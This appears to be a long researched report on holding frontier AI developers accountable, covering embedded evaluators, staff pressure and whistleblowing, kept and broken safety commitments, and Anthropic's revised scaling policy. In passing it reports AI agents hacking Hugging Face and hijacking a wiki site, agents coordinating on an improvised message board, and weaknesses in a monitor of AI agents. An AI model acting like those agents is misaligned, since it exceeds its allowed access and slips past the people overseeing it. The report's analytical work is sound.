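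Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

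### How these terms compare with Gujarat

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | METR; Anthropic gives free use of models | Transluce; OpenAI gives computing and space |
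| Who receives the full findings | The state regulator | The state regulator | Anthropic | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| What the company can keep from the public | Audits went to the regulator | Audits went to the regulator | Non-public information | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

METR and Transluce depend much less on payment from the companies they evaluate than auditors did under Gujarat's old system. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need a developer's fees. Accenture is closer to the old system, since the company it evaluates both chose it and pays it. Accenture has a reputation to protect, but that may not be enough to keep it impartial, since the rating agencies had reputations to protect too.

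All of these assessors are in a weaker position on selection, because even one that takes no money needs access, and the developer decides whether to invite it back. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the terms, and a harsh first report could make them worse for Transluce. The factory audits are also a reason for some caution about METR's long relationship with Anthropic, although replacing METR's staff every year would waste expertise that few people have.

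So far METR does not look like a captured auditor. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported one conclusion in its February risk report, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In October METR reported that one of its employees and a researcher from another organisation had found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents.

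METR also disagreed with part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A single number just under a round figure proves nothing, unlike the hundreds that researchers had in Gujarat. But outsiders learned how close the estimate was to 2 only because METR had seen the private version.

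Back-checks would be harder to copy in AI. The engineers in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to check. Even for the speed of Anthropic's progress, which is easier to measure, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how it did the analysis. A different answer from a second team would therefore not show that the first had been careless or dishonest.

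Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for assessors to confirm or refute. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this plan, and will test, among other claims, that models have not tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use. A second team could test the same claim on the same records, which would be a reasonable substitute for a back-check.

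The bigger difference from Gujarat is that the state regulator there could shut a plant after a bad report, while the OpenAI board committee that will get Transluce's full findings is part of the organisation being assessed. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves, and that companies should have to fix the faults that testers find. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, but until then a developer can mostly decide what to do with an unwelcome finding.

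A pooled fund would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to adopt, since a few large developers could pay into it and Anthropic has said it would prefer one. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can do the audits and several have ties to developers. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

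## How much do professional norms and staff pressure change what firms do?

A developer's own staff already have the access that outside assessors need the developer to grant. Some staff also care about safety for reasons unrelated to the company's profits.

Norms can change what people do even when there is no formal penalty for breaking them. A scientist may follow a safety rule because she agrees with it, or because she copies respected colleagues when nobody knows what is safe. She may also fear looking careless in front of them, as nuclear executives did at INPO's annual meetings.

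Skilled staff can also leave, which costs their employer money. Suppose a developer pays 1,000 researchers an average of $1 million a year, and they would want 5 per cent more to work for a company they thought careless. Being thought careless would then add $50 million a year to the developer's wage bill, so any safeguard that reassured the staff for less than that would save it money. The pressure is much weaker if the company can easily hire equally good people who don't mind, or if leaving means giving up valuable shares.

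### Biologists stop their own experiments

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared the experiments might create bacteria that spread disease or resisted antibiotics. Some of the scientists were giving up work they had wanted to do.

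No law or funding rule required scientists to observe the moratorium, but no scientist is known to have broken it. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk. They agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments.

In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the recombinant DNA research it funded. A university that ignored them could lose its grants. Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow them, though many said they would.

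The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments came before the funding rules, so the professional norm was probably the main reason for it. But conditions were favourable, since few laboratories could do the work, the delay was short, and nobody had a product to sell yet. Scientists also had little to gain from cheating, because they would get no credit for a discovery until they published it. The norm had less influence on secret work. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference while their government was building a hidden biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

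Compliance became harder when laboratories began competing. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the rat gene for insulin and used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and its leaders later had to explain what had happened to a Senate committee. The next year a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to work on the human insulin gene, because the rules required the highest level of containment. The winner was Genentech, a young company that avoided this requirement by building the gene from chemicals.

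Most scientists therefore followed the rules even when this was expensive, but by then they could lose grants for breaking them. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost NIH funding after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval.

### Gene-synthesis companies check their orders

Somebody could try to order part of a dangerous virus from the companies that make custom DNA for biologists. In 2009, two large suppliers proposed a cheap, fully automatic check on orders. Some of their rivals had drafted a code under which experts would review suspicious orders. Before the end of the year, the two suppliers joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check who the customer is and have people review the orders that a computer flags.

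The consortium had more than 30 members by the mid-2020s and says they account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity, but there is no official count to check that figure against. When outsiders have tested compliance, many suppliers, including some members, have filled orders they should have stopped.

Screening DNA orders is fairly cheap because a computer clears most of them and nonprofits offer free software. The main cost is the time of the experts who examine the rest, and that cost falls more slowly than the price of DNA. If screening costs an average of $5 an order, that is 2.5 per cent of a $200 order but 10 per cent of a $50 one. New suppliers with low prices therefore have more reason to skip it.

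At the start of 2026, governments still left screening largely voluntary. US guidance has recommended it since 2010. In 2024 the White House said federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain has voluntary guidance. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, and early in 2026 US senators introduced a bill to require it.

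The founding companies began screening before any government guidance took effect, and mainly for the benefit of people other than their customers, which suggests they were following a norm. But they also knew that American officials were drafting guidance, and an attack using one company's DNA could have ruined it and brought strict regulation on the others. The norm was easy to keep because screening cost little and also protected the firms.

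### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They described "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

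A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Almost a quarter withheld their names, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave theirs.

The letter can hardly count as staff pressure on management, given who signed it. Both companies endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Almost eight weeks earlier, Anthropic had also called for a globally coordinated way to pause, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Employees may have argued for that position in private, but the letter mostly supported what their employers had already said. Its larger effect may have been to show each company that people at its rivals had the same worries, which Askell and colleagues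 think makes cooperation easier.

OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated hacks by their models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, attributes this partly to concern among staff, though the hacks alone might have been reason enough. OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

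### Resignations, warnings and leaks

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that "competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety". In early September Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said neither company was acting responsibly.

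Nolan reports that two senior Anthropic researchers who stayed publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's statement. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that developers carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. By early October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had also quit. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called for AI labs to run like nuclear plants.

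*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, and that calls for a slowdown from the companies' chief executives added to it. Altman promised outside assessors more access that same month, and Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run in November. The timing fits the idea that the resignations mattered, but both companies were also dealing with the aftermath of the hacks, so nobody can say how much the resignations contributed.

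Months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times reported this exchange, drawing on messages it had seen, and Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of its report in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees said that the company added no security measures. If their account is right, they followed professional norms, but the company put its release date first.

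Employees can misjudge a danger too. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and OpenAI's on-call staff traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board. The staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Leaks to the press had a clearer effect. OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. The leak and the reporting almost certainly led OpenAI to confirm it, but too late to protect the wiki.

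### Who is allowed to speak?

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox revealed them. Anthropic dropped non-disparagement clauses from its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

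Meta still enforces non-disparagement terms. An emergency arbitration ruling bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and each breach could cost her $50,000.

The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies out of 10. These are some of the scores for the top four:

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
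|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all criteria | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Protection for going public as a last resort | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Checks for retaliation for a year after a case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other five companies averaged 1 or less. The institute gave a zero wherever it found no information, so some companies may have better policies than their scores suggest.

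A good written policy does not determine what happens to staff who speak out. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

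The public statements do not show who is right. Either way, the firings could make other employees more guarded with outside assessors, who rely on staff to explain the records.

Laws in California and Illinois protect AI employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of those laws, to the authorities. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees who talk to a newspaper, as the OpenAI employees did about the wiki, get much less protection.

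Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that more employees report wrongdoing when the law rewards them for it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees exposed about 17 per cent of frauds at large American companies, more than auditors or the SEC did. Most of the employees whose names became known lost their jobs or had their duties changed. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money that the government recovers, employees exposed about 41 per cent of cases.

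### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. Bengio also runs LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to hire such staff.

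Bengio accepts that staff have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives could only do so because they worked there. Some jobs are also hard to do from outside. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

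The economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how, when an organisation gets worse, the people who care most tend to leave first, and then nobody is left to complain. Leaving puts pressure on a developer only if it struggles to replace the person or if the departure changes what others do. Coxon's departure probably changed what others did. A safety researcher who quietly takes a new job may achieve much less, and the company loses a critic.

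Employees who threaten to leave together have far more power than one who threatens to leave alone. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The staff had used their power against the board, which was supposed to restrain the company. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt.

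### Does money wear norms down?

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. Staff pressure was very probably the main cause, since few customers or investors had objected.

Google dropped that promise in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also moved away from earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. When the Pentagon pressured Anthropic in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to resist. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Money partly explains these changes,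 but governments had also become much keener on military AI.

The biological cases are also ambiguous. NIH began relaxing its recombinant DNA rules in the late 1970s, just as some leading scientists were founding companies, but by then most experts also thought the experiments were less dangerous than they had feared.

AI employees still seem to care about safety as their companies grow, judging by the number who signed "Pacing the Frontier". But they now have more money at stake if they act on that concern. Nolan wrote in September that Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. An employee with a thousandth of 1 per cent of a company worth that much would own $20 million of shares, and might lose any not yet earned by resigning. A listing could also make it easier to resign, since people who have sold their shares can afford to leave.

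## Have AI companies done what they promised?

Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise only if the promise was specific. AI companies made two large sets of promises to governments, one to the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Most were broad, but in Seoul the companies promised to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025.

### What they signed

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

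- have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, which is called red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a thief would need to copy a model)
- reward outsiders who report faults
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do, and the risks
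- do research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies were to start immediately and continue until laws covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. Read literally, it did not cover a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

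Under the Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. They may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

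Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed on 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, three days before the deadline.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, the four indicators for the commitment on harms to society are whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

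Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, 480 scores in all, and the whole team settled disagreements. They used only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. A company got 1 if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Small gaps mean little, because a single indicator is worth 3.3 points and accounts for the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. The two scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, compared with about half if they had guessed at random.

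Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, while the other companies averaged about 40 per cent. These comparisons are almost the same, since all six Forum members signed in July. Inflection, the only other company to sign that month, scored just 37 per cent. The six members also include some of the world's richest companies, which can afford more safety work and more staff to document it.

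Wang and colleagues also gave companies that made no sound or image models full marks on the four indicators for labelling AI-generated sound and images. Those four points are 13 per cent of the maximum score, as much as Apple scored in total. The average for the labelling commitment was 92 per cent, but the eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

### What a zero means

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

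A company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the 11 had little to protect because they mostly did not develop models. But at least one company scored on each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

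Companies scored an average of 34 per cent on the promise to reward outsiders who report faults, and eight scored zero. A zero is more revealing here, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Even companies that offered rewards often excluded important problems. In 2024 OpenAI's scheme did not cover faults in its models, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's schemes excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the commitment was vague enough that such a scheme arguably complied.

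A score of 1 can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53 per cent is therefore the share of indicators for which companies had published acceptable evidence, and the share of promises they kept could be higher or lower.

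### Who published a safety framework?

The Seoul deadline is easier to check, because a company either published a framework or did not. This table combines lists from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*:

| | Original 16 signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
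| Draft by March 2025, final version in August 2025 | xAI | |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Nothing by late 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI on its devices, but neither covered severe risks in the way the commitments required. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

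Some companies published frameworks that did not meet the terms of the commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged at the deadline that ten of the original 16 companies had failed to fulfil at least one part of it. The group gave six of them an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

Still, the deadline seems to have changed what many companies did. In August 2024 METR analysed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted theirs in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the pledge cannot explain them. By March 2025 there were nine more frameworks (METR, 2025), and several of them came out in the last days before the deadline, which is hard to explain without the pledge.

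Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign, and neither has published a framework. This is weaker evidence because companies that already meant to publish one had less reason to avoid signing.

The effect of the White House commitments is harder to see. Four of the July signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum that same month, and OpenAI and Anthropic later signed agreements that gave the US government's AI Safety Institute access to test their models. Both steps fit the commitments, but the companies might have taken them anyway. Wang and colleagues say that public information does not show what companies would have done without the commitments.

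### What the frameworks say

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reviewed the 12 published frameworks. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only six contained all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The Seoul text allowed other kinds of threshold, so a missing capability threshold is not always a breach. But a framework without conditions for stopping lacks the most important part of the commitment.

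Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed how specific the frameworks were by scoring each one on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42 with 24. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

Those scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational and note that older industries took decades to develop such practices. Combining the best score any company got on each criterion gives 54 per cent, which is a better measure of what companies could do now. A company could therefore triple the median score using only commitments its competitors have already made.

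The frameworks were fairly good at explaining how the company decides whether to release a model, and ten of the 12 scored at least half marks. They were much worse at stating how much risk the company would accept, and every company scored below 25 per cent on this. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable test, and phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause in development. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, an outsider can rarely show that it broke the promise.

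Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification when they revised their frameworks. The Seoul text required them to give public reasons for such changes.

Rankings also depend on what the assessor measures. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta (21 per cent) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20 per cent) because Meta's framework was more explicit about how a disaster might happen. AI Lab Watch, a project that also counts other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

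### Late and missing reports

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the Seoul deadline with a draft that applied only to future models "not currently in development", as *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* recounts. It had promised a revised version within three months, but missed that date too. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results.

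The final framework came out in August, along with a model card for Grok 4. According to Stelling and colleagues, the framework left out specific capability thresholds in the draft, and Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. A company that sets its limits after testing a model can choose limits that the model meets.

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, so any danger the card might have described was already present.

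OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and said it did not need one because the model was not at the frontier. This defence was more reasonable, because OpenAI already had more capable models and both sets of commitments mainly covered the most advanced ones. But a less capable model can still do harm, for example if it is cheaper and more people use it. In both cases the company decided for itself whether its promise applied.

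### Grades from a campaigning organisation

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than these two sets of promises. Its Summer 2026 edition assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and a C as 2.

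| | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

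The last column illustrates symbolic adoption well. Z.ai and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and none of the four has published a framework. Z.ai got the same grade as Alibaba, and Mistral got the same grade as DeepSeek.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Some of this movement may come from changes to the index, which added indicators for major safety incidents and military use and gained a new reviewer. xAI also declined to answer the institute's survey for the first time. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so its lower grade means very little.

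The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of its indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey.

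The reviewers could also weight the indicators within each area as they liked. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means everyone chose C or some chose A and others F.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, even though these companies' customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.

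A strict panel is more likely to lower every company's grade than to change their ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI also ranked in the top two in the studies by Wang and by Stelling, which used quite different methods. But all three assessments rely heavily on what companies publish, so they could overrate a company that is better at describing safety than at practising it.

### Kept, broken, vague or impossible to check

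Companies most reliably kept the promises that required little of them or helped them sell their products. All 16 White House signatories published descriptions of what their models could do, which also served as advertising. All 16 also belonged to a consortium run by the US government, which fulfilled their promise to join a forum for sharing information. Far fewer took harder steps. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list.

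The clearest broken promises are the missing Seoul frameworks. Inflection's matters less than the others, because the company had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed and was unlikely to build a frontier model. Mistral and Z.ai still develop and release large models. Microsoft and Meta probably also broke their White House commitment to test for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself. Transformer reported that neither company appeared to test for it in 2024. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

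Many of the White House promises were too vague to break. Nobody can say how much a company must do to "advance privacy", for example. Wang and colleagues had to write their own test of whether companies had empowered their trust and safety teams, and only Google and Inflection scored on it. The companies also promised to test models before release, but did not specify how thoroughly. OpenAI therefore kept that promise, at least on paper, even though employees told the Washington Post that it had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew the results.

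Other promises may be clear enough, but outsiders cannot see whether companies keep them. These include promises about the security of model weights, private warnings between companies, and most of what happens inside a company after it publishes a framework. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how much of their frameworks they had carried out. Anthropic and Meta said they had fully implemented most of the policies, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still working on theirs. Anthropic and Meta may have done more, or OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have judged their own progress more strictly.

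Outside evaluators could settle such questions if they were free to publish their findings. Stelling and colleagues checked whether 12 companies had promised not to interfere with evaluators' reports, and all 12 scored zero. Anthropic's 2026 terms for METR come closer to that promise.

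## Can an AI company keep a costly promise when its rivals do not?

A pause pledge may be the most expensive promise an AI developer can make. The developer agrees to stop training or releasing a model if adequate safeguards are not in place, which could mean months without a new product while rivals catch up. Anthropic made the best-known one in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped it in February 2026.

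### The 2023 pledge

Anthropic (2023) modelled its policy loosely on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It made a series of if-then commitments. If a model could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have particular safeguards in place. If they were not ready, it would delay the release of its models or "pause the scaling" of them, meaning it would stop making them more capable.

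To catch models before they became dangerous, Anthropic planned to test them at every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). The tests would trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose that danger point is 600 units, so warnings start at 100. A model that passes at 99 would be tested again by 396 and fail, and Anthropic could still stop before 600.

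Under the pledge, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. According to a footnote, other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

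### A wider exception and stronger safeguards

The second version, in October 2024, kept the pledge but greatly widened the exception, as Williams and Freund (2026) of the research organisation GovAI point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The exception now applied if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that its models would add little to the existing risk, but it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in 2023. The new exception was in a footnote, and many people still thought the pledge was binding.

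The policy led to stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model would not help novices make chemical or biological weapons. These included classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a policy like this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that the work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and that a public goal made it harder for them to refuse. He has an interest in defending the policy, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he suspects that the focus on preventing model theft took attention away from ordinary security.

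Anthropic made the security part of ASL-3 easier to meet in the same month. On 14 May it removed the requirement to protect models against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to the weights. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by employees. Karnofsky thinks stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both arguments may be right, but a company that must soon meet a standard is badly placed to judge how strict it should be.

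### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separates the steps it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

| What models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
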